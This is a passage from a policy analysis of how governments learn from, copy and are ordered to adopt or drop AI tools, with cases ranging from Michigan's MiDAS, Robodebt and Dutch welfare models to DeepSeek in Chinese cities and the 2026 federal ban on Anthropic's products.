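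Officials' prior views can affect their willingness to learn from other governments, even when they have nothing to announce. Volden, Butler and colleagues (2017), in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, described other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies to US municipal officials and offered them more information. Officials ideologically opposed to a policy were less willing to learn about it, though emphasising its success, or its adoption by members of their own party, reduced the bias. This finding probably applies more to decision tools that look for benefit fraud than to drafting tools, on which opinion doesn't divide so neatly by party.

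### When evidence changes what officials do

The best test of how officials respond to results involves messages to residents rather than software. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group of behavioural scientists, helped US city departments test changes to the messages they sent residents, such as a simpler letter asking people to pay overdue traffic fines. In each trial, randomly chosen residents received the new version, and the city compared their behaviour with that of the others. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up all 73 trials, which covered 67 departments in 30 cities, and checked whether the city had since used any of the tested messages.

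The conditions for learning were nearly ideal. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. Each city had tested the message on its own residents, so officials didn't have to judge whether a result from elsewhere would apply. Years later, 14 of the 15 officials who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly.

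Even so, the cities adopted the tested messages in only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent. The strength of the evidence made little difference. They adopted 25 percent of messages that had no effect or a harmful one, 25 percent of those with a positive effect that could have been due to chance, and 30 percent of those with a statistically significant benefit. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but with so few trials that difference could also be due to chance.

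Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial. Cities that had been sending it adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials (67 percent), compared with 6 of 52 (12 percent) when the message was new. The gap was just as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so it does not simply reflect better-run cities. It was also nearly identical for emails and paper letters, which rules out postage as the main reason. The researchers had asked 118 people, most of them academics or specialists in such trials, to predict the gap. On average they predicted 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

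DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a reminder every year, sending it is somebody's job, and changing the words is easy. If a letter existed only for the trial, the city had to find staff and set up a process to keep sending it, and usually didn't. Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place, even in two cases where the message had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

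Evidence seemed to influence adoption when cities were already sending a message. They adopted 9 of the 10 new versions with a significant benefit and 5 of the 11 without one. These numbers are small, and adoption was less closely related to the size of the benefit than to whether it was significant.

The researchers also estimated how far a trial changed an official's mind. In their model, an official starts with a belief about how much the new message helps and then combines it with the trial's result:

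new belief = w × trial result + (1 − w) × old belief

w = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the trial's error)

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and is small if the official is already confident or the trial is imprecise. Judging from what the cities did, w was about 0.13 for the median trial, and officials initially expected a gain of 0.4 percentage points. A trial that found a gain of 10 points would therefore have left a typical official expecting a gain of less than 2 points. The estimates are rough, especially the one for the initial belief, but they are consistent with officials having already largely made up their minds.

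When surveyed about what would help them adopt messages that had worked, city staff most often chose having leaders make adoption a priority. They chose stronger evidence and reminders least often.

Evidence seemed to matter more in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors attending a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in each municipality whether it sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

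In a separate experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities could give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Many were willing to do so, and they would give up more tickets for larger studies. On average they moved their own estimates towards the study's findings, although about a quarter did not change theirs. This is closer to diffusion than the American trials, because these officials were learning from other places' results, while each American city learned from its own.

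The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors invited to hear the evidence with mayors who weren't. DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong evidence with weak evidence among officials who all received it. A mayor might well start sending letters on hearing that they work, without caring much whether the gain is two points or five. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation with no research behind it might have had a similar effect. More than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended still weren't sending letters afterwards, so the Brazilian result is not that far from the American one.

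Routines may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that, among attending municipalities that already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42 percent to adopt its recommended wording. The estimate for other changes, such as starting to send a letter, was 3 percent. The 42 percent estimate has a wide margin of error, and another model fits the data about as well. Brazilian mayors also have considerable power over local policy, so they could give the letters the priority that American staff said was missing.

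If AI tools follow the same pattern, agencies will take up drafting tools easily, whatever the trials find, because officials already write letters every day and Copilot appears inside the program they use. Agencies would be less likely to check the results, because someone would have to start reading a sample of the letters every month and recording the errors, and cities seldom kept up new routines, even ones that had shown clear benefits. This is an extrapolation from tax reminders and traffic fines, and AI tools cost more and carry more political weight. But it suggests that better evidence alone would change less than the people producing it hope.

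### Learning from other governments' failures

Governments that are slow to adopt successful policies might still abandon ones that have failed elsewhere. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, tested this on the welfare-to-work policies that US states adopted after the 1996 welfare reform. Comparing pairs of the 50 states from 1997 to 2002, he found that when both states had the same policy and it was failing in one, the other was much more likely to abandon it. He counted a policy as failing if it did not get welfare recipients into work, reduce the rolls or reduce poverty.

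The effect required a professional legislature, and it had other limits. According to the Batten School, states learned mainly from states with similar politics, and conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies had failed in liberal states. Welfare was unusually well suited to learning because every state counted its recipients and how many found work, whereas no comparable count exists for AI tools.

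A government also has to admit a failure before others can learn from it. In *Mea Culpa*, James (2021) compares failed juvenile justice policies in Texas and Washington to find out when officials acknowledge failure, and points to the role of data collection. In three of the best-known failures of decision tools, auditors, courts or journalists had to bring out most of the facts.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies in benefit claims. For almost two years it issued fraud findings without any employee reviewing the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed amount. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these findings, it found that 93 percent were wrong. Where an employee had played some part, the error rate was still about 44 percent, so human involvement was a weak safeguard. The agency stopped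 issuing automatic findings in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

In October 2015 the US Department of Labor reminded all states that they must independently verify a computer match, and hear from the claimant, before cutting off benefits. This was coercion more than learning, since the department pays for the states' administration of unemployment insurance and can withhold the money. The reminder did not prevent a similar episode in California, where the unemployment agency stopped payment at the end of 2020 on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2022 that more than half were legitimate. California was facing enormous pandemic fraud and had to act quickly, much as the governors had with their stay-at-home orders.

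Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the recipient supplied no payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half, the system would assume an income of A$500 in every fortnight and demand repayment of benefits the student had been entitled to.

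The government conceded in court in November 2019 that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The Federal Court later put them at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against the method on legal grounds before the scheme began, but officials did not act on the advice.

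Claimants who sued over Michigan's MiDAS system alleged that it had also averaged earnings, spreading a quarter's income evenly over its weeks. Michigan was ending automatic findings of fraud in the same months that Australia was starting to raise automatic debts. Australian officials could hardly have learned from Michigan's errors, because Michigan did not review them until more than a year later.

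The Robodebt royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and the federal government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. The New South Wales Ombudsman published a report in 2021 on how agencies could automate decisions lawfully, but it was responding to the state revenue office's use of software to order banks to hand over debtors' money, rather than to Robodebt. Few changes outside Australia can be traced to Robodebt with any confidence.

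The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for closer checks. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory. The tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back years of benefits over minor errors. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

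SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

These two cases had the widest effects. The Netherlands opened a national register of government algorithms in December 2022 and made its data protection authority responsible for coordinating their supervision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and members of the European Parliament cited the childcare scandal while negotiating it. The cases changed rules, but agencies kept introducing the tools. DWP launched its advances model in the year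 the Dutch government fell, and that model also later prompted questions about nationality.

Dutch cities responded more directly. Rotterdam suspended its own model for selecting welfare recipients for investigation in 2021, after the city's audit office warned that it could be biased. Amsterdam then tried to build a fairer one, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025. The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it and consulted welfare recipients, who objected to the model. In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model again wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city dropped it. Amsterdam met all three of Shipan and Volden's conditions. It could see what had gone wrong nearby, it was in no hurry, and its politicians had good reason to fear another scandal, but it stopped only after running its own pilot.

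## How agencies copy leaders and compete with rivals

An agency can copy a government it admires or compete with a rival just by knowing that the other has bought an AI tool. Officials can nearly always find this out, but they can rarely find good evidence of what the tool did elsewhere.

### Copying under uncertainty

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They attributed some of the similarity to orders, some to professions, whose members take the same courses and join the same associations, and much of the rest to uncertainty. When managers don't understand a technology well, or can't agree on what they want from it, they copy an organisation that looks successful to save the effort of searching for their own solution. For example, Japan in the late nineteenth century sent officers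 to France to study its courts and police, and to Britain to study its navy and postal system.

Organisations can copy in this way whether or not the copied practice works better. DiMaggio and Powell also expected organisations to grow alike faster when they could see fewer alternatives to copy. They offered these ideas as hypotheses but did not test them in the article. AI tools closely fit the conditions they described. Few officials can explain why a chatbot gets one question right and the next one wrong, and "efficiency" may mean fewer staff, shorter queues or better letters.

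An agency can choose whom to copy by size, as the cities that followed a larger neighbour's smoking policy may have done, or by reputation. A central government can also choose the leaders. China's cabinet, the State Council, has selected 17 national zones for innovation, and local governments run pilot projects, aiming to extend the successful ones to other areas, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). Officials elsewhere have good reason to watch these places because they may have to follow them later.

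News of what leaders are doing spreads through conferences, awards and the press, and most of it is positive. The National Association of State Chief Information Officers, for example, gives US states yearly awards for technology projects, and the states write the entries themselves. Officials also visit leaders in person, where hosts naturally show their tools at their best. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025) briefed legislators who planned to visit neighbouring Shenzhen in May 2025 to see how officials there used AI. The proposed stops were a district data bureau, a public service hall, a court and a company.

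Following others also reduces the political risk of a bad choice. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 percent chance of failing embarrassingly, and the first mayor to buy one would lose 10 points of public standing if it failed. The expected loss is 3 points. Once most comparable cities have a chatbot, a mayor might lose only 2 points for the same failure, because he or she can reply that everyone made the same mistake. The expected loss then falls to 0.6 points. A mayor without a chatbot, who used to lose nothing, may now lose a point for seeming outdated. Buying is now politically safer, although the chatbot is as likely to fail as before.

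Fan, Jing and Chen (2025), in *Bringing in horizontal strategic interactions*, found this kind of behaviour among China's provincial governments. They studied e-participation (citizens taking part in government online), a reform that local officials had to implement but felt ambivalent about. The researchers argue that the provinces mainly wanted to avoid blame, so they followed one another in deciding how much priority to give the reform. Their statistical models, which test whether provinces' priorities depend on one another, support this. The tendency was weaker where officials had patronage ties, presumably because a powerful patron gives some of the protection they would otherwise get from following other provinces. The reform was already mandatory, so the study concerns how much effort provinces made rather than whether they adopted it.

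Emulation of a leader can start with one admired adopter. A bandwagon is slightly different, because agencies join it only once enough others have adopted to make the choice seem safe.

### Racing for investment and promotion

When governments compete, each one's gain from adopting a tool depends on what its rivals do. If a city buys a drafting tool to convince investors that it is the most advanced city in the region, the benefit shrinks once a rival city buys one too. A city that buys the tool to shorten its queues gets shorter queues whether or not other cities have it.

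*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* describes how Chinese cities, especially second-tier ones, compete for AI talent with their own policies. A city's offices can help by buying AI firms' products and showing them to others. In March 2025 the port city of Xiamen published 110 possible uses of AI in its departments, each with contact details. The contacts were presumably there to make sales pitches easier, according to a comment accompanying *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of the uses were innocuous, such as catching omissions in paperwork, but several involved mass surveillance or predictive policing. Shenzhen's Longgang district wants to be the world's "first launch" site for new AI applications, according to its government's industrial support measures, *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*. It offers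 to pay up to 30 percent of a firm's computing bill, with a limit of 6 million yuan (about $830,000).

Officials also compete for promotion. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005) found that Chinese provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) found no link between growth and party rank, and attributed rank to factional ties, education and revenue collection. Even if growth matters little, an official who thinks superiors notice conspicuous successes has a reason to achieve one before anyone else does.

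The same rivalry can weaken safeguards. Suppose two cities can each launch a chatbot now or test it for three months first. A city that launches first gets attention worth 10, and the two split it if they launch together. An untested chatbot causes expected harm of 4, and a tested one causes 1. The table gives one city's result for each combination of choices.

| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
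|---|---|---|
| City tests first | 4 | −1 |
| City launches now | 6 | 1 |

Each city does better by launching now, whatever its rival does, so both launch untested chatbots and end up with 1 each. If both had tested, they would have had 4 each. Launching untested is the better choice whenever half the prize is bigger than the extra harm (here, when the prize is above 6). If residents bear most of the harm and officials feel only a third of it, a prize above 2 is enough. A higher authority that made both cities test would leave each better off, and neither would fall behind the other.

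Rivalry also distorts the evidence agencies learn from. A city that wants to look more advanced than its neighbours has little reason to publish its chatbot's mistakes, so the next agency to buy one hears mostly about successes.

Countries also compete over government AI. The White House called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan concerns industry, but it recommends that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies regularly compare their adoption of AI tools with that of competitors and adversaries. It also recommends giving all federal employees whose work could benefit access to the most advanced language models. Comparing levels of adoption encourages speed, since testing a tool for longer doesn't raise a country's level. Officials in China also follow foreign plans. Slides on the website of the Fujian Department of Industry and Information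 Technology list French, British and American plans for AI in government as parts of one global wave of reform.

### DeepSeek in Chinese local government

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Any agency could therefore download it and run it on government computers without paying for a licence or sending data outside government.

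Longgang was the first district in Shenzhen to deploy DeepSeek's R1. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reports that the district had launched 34 AI applications for its own departments since 2024, using Chinese models. It therefore already had the network and staff to add R1 in days. Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that R1 served over 20,000 civil servants there. Other governments soon followed, and many claimed to be the first in some respect.

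| Date in 2025 | Government | What it announced | First at what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Longgang district, Shenzhen | R1 on the district's internal network | First government body in Shenzhen |
| 9 February | Suzhou | R1 and an older DeepSeek model on the city's computing platform | |
| 15 February | Futian district, Shenzhen | 70 "AI employees" | China's first rules for AI that assists government |
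| 16 February | Shenzhen | R1 for all city agencies | First city in Guangdong province |
| 21 February | High-tech zone, Zhengzhou | R1 on local servers and "digital civil servants" | First district in Zhengzhou |
| 4 March | Beijing | A round-the-clock assistant for businesses | |

The Futian claim comes from Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). The Zhengzhou claim comes from the Zhengzhou Evening News (2025), which reported new moves in the city "almost every day". Almost any government can be first if it compares itself with a small enough group. An agency that only wanted to resemble Shenzhen would have little reason to claim this, which suggests that officials were also competing with their peers.

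*Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reported that by 17 February at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek. The Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 such provincial and city governments by early March, according to the Jamestown Foundation. That is about one in five of China's provincial and prefecture-level governments, if the count covers only those levels. If the two figures are comparable, the number doubled roughly once a week. Both probably depend heavily on what governments chose to announce.

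Most of the tools drafted text or answered questions. Futian's "employees" processed documents across 240 administrative tasks, and Beijing's assistant helped firms register. Hotlines for residents' complaints were another common use. Guangzhou reported that DeepSeek and other new technologies had cut callers' average wait by 43 percent.

Some uses came closer to deciding cases. The city of Linyi added DeepSeek to a system that builds credit profiles of businesses. Shenzhen Daily links that system to 3.66 billion yuan of loans. Guiyang used DeepSeek to help dispatch emergency services. In Futian, staff uploaded the record of a case discussion and the system drafted the administrative penalty within seconds, according to Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*. An official still issues the penalty, but may be less inclined to reconsider it once a draft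 exists.

Shenzhen described its vetting in the most detail. EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) mentions functionality, security and stress tests, including simulations of peak demand to ensure reliability. The functionality tests may have covered whether the system's answers were right, but EyeShenzhen gives no error rates. Shenzhen launched R1 for every city agency 27 days after the model's release, and eight of those days were the Spring Festival holiday.

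Futian reported that more than 95 percent of format corrections were accurate, that checking documents took 90 percent less time, and that the share of residents' requests sent to the right category had risen from 70 to 95 percent. These are the district's own figures, and they measure layout and sorting, not whether penalty notices punish the right people.

Futian had also written its rules before R1 existed. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) reports that each department has had to name a staff member to oversee the system since September 2024. A Futian official told reporters that this "guardian" would answer for any problems. The draft rules also required departments to evaluate each robot regularly and use the result to decide whether to keep it, according to the Futian District Human Resources Bureau's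 replies to residents' comments, *福田区人力资源局关于《福田区智能机器人雇员管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》意见征集的情况反馈表*. Jiang and colleagues don't mention evaluations or guardians in Guangzhou or Hohhot, but a short news report could easily have left them out.

### Why it spread so fast

The simplest of several explanations observers gave for the speed is cost. A Guangzhou official said that open source had lowered the threshold for using AI at every level of government. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) adds that the best models had previously been foreign or closed, which made them expensive or risky for state bodies. But cheap software still needs computers to run on and people to check it. Li, Ruan and Wu, in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an article on the problems of using DeepSeek in government services, describe approval systems in which AI greatly shortened some steps but the extra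 staff needed to review its work raised the total cost. A government eager to show savings quickly could be tempted to skip the review.

Li and colleagues say that some places adopted DeepSeek out of a sense of "you do it, so I do it too", without working out what they needed, and that a few exaggerated their results. Li and colleagues work for a company that sells AI to governments and recommends careful planning, so they had an interest in making rushed projects look bad. But they were also criticising potential customers, which makes the complaint more believable.

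Hospitals seem to have felt similar pressure. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a review of how Chinese hospitals used the model, links its rapid adoption to hospitals' fear of looking technologically backward and suggests that this fear led them to highlight successes and understate limitations.

The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on competition. It attributes the surge partly to provincial authorities wanting to attract investment and show they were competent administrators at a time when many local governments were deep in debt. Zhengzhou's party chief made the link to investment when he told officials to master DeepSeek and also talked about combining AI with the city's industries.

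Officials were also responding to signals from above. China's premier launched the "AI+" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy and government, in March 2024. Xi Jinping, China's leader, met DeepSeek's founder on 17 February 2025. *DeepSeek*, a Jamestown Foundation study of the model's political uses, quotes a district official in Shaanxi province who called adopting AI "not optional but mandatory", and reports that a county party secretary in Guangxi ordered staff to download DeepSeek. It describes some of the local experiments as attention-seeking and perhaps more symbolic than substantive.

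Local governments received mixed signals about how quickly to adopt AI. In September 2024, China's internet regulator advised government departments not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions. Five months later, several cities were urging officials to use DeepSeek to help make decisions. Beijing did not issue guidelines on how government should use such models until October 2025, so for most of that year local leaders could choose which signal to follow.

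Experts also spread the idea between cities. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, gave the DeepSeek lecture that Zhengzhou's officials attended on 15 February. By August he had advised twice as many government units as in the previous year, and all of them wanted to know how to use AI, according to *Six months after DeepSeek’s breakthrough, China speeds on with AI* (2025). Governments that hear the same advice from the same person may well make the same choice without paying attention to one another.

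### Telling the causes apart

Many governments announced the same tool within weeks, and the richest cities were among the earliest. All these explanations predict roughly that pattern. It would be hard to separate them with event history analysis, because most of the 72 governments adopted within about a month, and Adam's simulation suggests that false neighbour effects are most likely when adoption is that fast.

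Longgang, Suzhou and Shenzhen had all announced their deployments before Xi met DeepSeek's founder, so that meeting can't explain the earliest adopters. It could have contributed to the jump from eight governments to 72.

Openness alone probably wasn't enough either. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had published capable open models in 2024, yet The Star described DeepSeek as the first specific model that officials had been urged to use for decisions. DeepSeek's R1 was better than earlier open models and also famous. Researchers could separate quality from fame by counting how many governments had been quietly running Alibaba's models before January 2025. If many had, the main change in February was the publicity.

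Xi's remarks in July 2025 offer another test of whether signals from the top were the main cause of adoption. He named AI among the fields to which local governments were paying too much attention, and asked whether every province had to develop industries in them. He was talking about industrial investment rather than office software, but officials used to reading such cues might have applied the remarks to both. If signals were the main cause, new announcements should have fallen in August and September, most sharply where leaders were hoping for promotion, whereas the remarks should have made little difference if governments adopted because R1 was cheap and useful.

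Emulation and competition are harder to tell apart. Emulating governments should follow high-status places such as Shenzhen or Beijing, however far away they are. Competing governments should respond most to places that want the same investors, often nearby cities of similar size. A researcher could identify each city's rivals from the firms and projects it bid for before 2025, then check whether a rival's announcement raised the city's chance of adopting more than Shenzhen's did. This might work with adoption dates accurate to the day, although rival cities also tend to have similar economies and technology departments, which could lead them to adopt at similar times anyway.

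Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, studied how US cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where states didn't require the rules, a city's own characteristics predicted early adoption but gradually stopped predicting later adoption. Tolbert and Zucker took this as a sign that the rules had become something a proper city was supposed to have. DeepSeek may have spread in the same way. Longgang's 34 earlier applications suggest that its government had a use for R1 and could run it. If the cities that joined in March had no such history, and their workload and staff were similar to those of cities that stayed out, emulation or pressure from above would be the more likely cause.

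Purchasing files would be better evidence than any of these statistical tests, but few are public. If officials cite Longgang's system in a proposal, or request money to visit it, that is direct evidence of influence. If they instead warn that a neighbouring city will win a particular factory, that points to competition.

It would also help to know which governments used the tool after announcing it, since a purely symbolic adopter could stop at the announcement. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) proposes looking for traces of AI writing in the documents governments publish. In a pilot study of ten sources, some of them Chinese, these traces were close to zero in 2021, but by 2026 they were statistically significant in four of the ten. Applied city by city, the method could distinguish offices that drafted with DeepSeek from those that only held a launch. It would not detect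 systems that sort complaints or build credit profiles, because these don't produce prose.

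## How orders, funding conditions and bans spread or stop AI tools

Of the four causes of diffusion, only coercion depends on a higher authority. That authority can order agencies to adopt something or to stop using it, tie funding to adoption, or pass a law that overrides theirs.

### How each instrument affects pace and variety

An order to adopt an AI tool sets a deadline, so agencies adopt at about the same time, whether or not they have a use for the tool. If the order names a product, they all end up with the same one. If it only sets a general duty, such as having an AI strategy, each agency complies in its own way, and those with more staff usually do it better.

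Funding spreads AI tools more slowly than orders do, and only among governments that want the money. Suppose a chatbot costs a city $100,000 a year and officials think it is worth $70,000. They won't buy it at full price, but if the state offers to pay half, the city gains $20,000 by buying. Testing the chatbot first, for $15,000 of the city's own money, would use up most of that gain, so a city short of funds may skip the test. If the state requires the test and pays for it, testing spreads along with the chatbot.

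A discount is a weaker incentive, because an agency that refuses it loses only the discount. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, negotiated a price of $1 per user for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the offer ran until the end of October 2026.

An order to stop using an AI tool should take effect fastest, because an agency can block a website in an afternoon, while adopting a tool takes contracts, security checks and training. If the order bans only one supplier, it also reduces the variety of tools in use, because users move to the few suppliers that remain.

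A law that overrides lower ones usually limits local rules rather than the tools themselves. When a state forbids its cities to regulate AI, their rules no longer differ, and a worried city council loses its main way to slow a tool's adoption. Shipan and Volden's smoking study suggests how strong the effect of such laws can be.

### What the White House required of federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued its first full set of AI rules in March 2024 in memo M-24-10. The memo required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI use cases, and apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, whose title begins "Accelerating Federal Use of AI".

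OMB kept much of the first memo, so agencies still need a chief AI officer, an inventory, an impact assessment, testing before use, and trained staff to oversee the tools. But it merged the two categories of risky AI into one, called high-impact use, and relaxed several of the safeguards. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026) compares the two memos' safeguards one by one.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
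|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and quality of the data | Also the expected benefit, the cost, and a signature from someone accepting the risk |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the tool |
| Checks after launch | Continuous | At intervals the agency chooses |
| Telling the public | Plain-language notice required | Agencies encouraged to seek feedback |
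| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | Agencies must document possible effects on civil rights |
| People affected | Notice, human reconsideration and a way to opt out | A remedy or an appeal |

OMB also exempted pilot projects from the full safeguards if they are small, short and approved by the chief AI officer. This could greatly affect how AI tools spread, because most enter an agency as pilots. The 2024 and 2025 memos both let the chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to operations. Langevin considers the 2025 version more permissive, though the 2024 memo already contained this test.

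Neither memo told agencies to buy a particular tool, so any effect on the pace of adoption was indirect. Each created an official whose job includes promoting AI, and the second made every agency publish a strategy for using it. The effect on variety is easier to see, because agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21, most of them published in September and October 2025, differ widely. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for deciding which systems are risky. The Department of Labor has an assessment form that assigns each use a risk category, and it expects to grant no waivers. A much smaller agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., also expected to grant no waivers but was still writing its procedure for handling them.

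Some of this variety is sensible, since a tool that helps clinicians carries different risks from one that screens travellers. But Langevin separates differences in risk from differences in how thoroughly agencies can check for it. Some chief AI officers have technical staff, while others hold the post on an acting basis or alongside unrelated duties. When an order leaves the details to each agency, checks therefore tend to be weakest where staff are scarcest, even if every agency complies.

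M-25-21 was still the governing memo when Langevin wrote in March 2026. In December 2025, OMB had added a narrower memo, M-26-04, telling agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful and politically neutral.

### The order to remove Anthropic's products

Agencies responded much faster to an order to stop using an AI tool. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop those as well. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later,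 Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing any business with it.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces the response agency by agency, using internal messages the government had to hand over.

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, the AI platform it runs for other agencies |
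| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 27 February | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced the end of all use |
| 27 February | Health and Human Services | Told staff it would disable Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a pending request to authorise a Claude model |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced the end of all use, and removed the models within the week |
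| 3 March | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| 5 March | Pentagon | Gave its offices 180 days to remove the products from all systems |

An order to block a chatbot requires much less work than an order to publish an honest AI inventory. One administrator can block a chatbot, and GSA could cut off many agencies at once because they shared its platform. An honest inventory takes months and earns little credit. A 2023 study that Langevin cites could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI policies had required. Officials also risk far more by ignoring a presidential post than by filing a report late.

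The speed left agencies no time to find out what would break. Three days after Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, its staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The effects also reached companies that worked for civilian agencies. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

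Agencies were not learning from bad results. Anthropic said its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over restrictions, and the government did not contest this. The only problem in the record was that the ordinary commercial version had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. The Pentagon's written case that the company was a risk was four pages long and dated three days after Hegseth's announcement.

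In court, the government argued that the civilian agencies had been "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping" and had chosen among optional products. This is the usual objection to claims of diffusion, but here documents disproved it. Treasury had publicly announced that it was acting at the President's direction, and State Department staff had been ordered to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS" (the President). Judge Rita Lin rejected the government's account. Few studies of diffusion have evidence this good, and it is available here only because a company sued.

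Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after they began, and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using the products, most of them within hours. Five others, including Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs, had taken steps, but the record did not show that these were final. Other agencies had done nothing relevant, perhaps because they didn't use Claude. She rejected the claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and left every agency free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

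The Pentagon had also acted under a second statute, and Anthropic challenged that action in another court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

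The ban remains in force at the Pentagon for now but has largely collapsed elsewhere. By May, the company could not sign new defence contracts but could continue its work for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Access has varied even within the Pentagon. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, but parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

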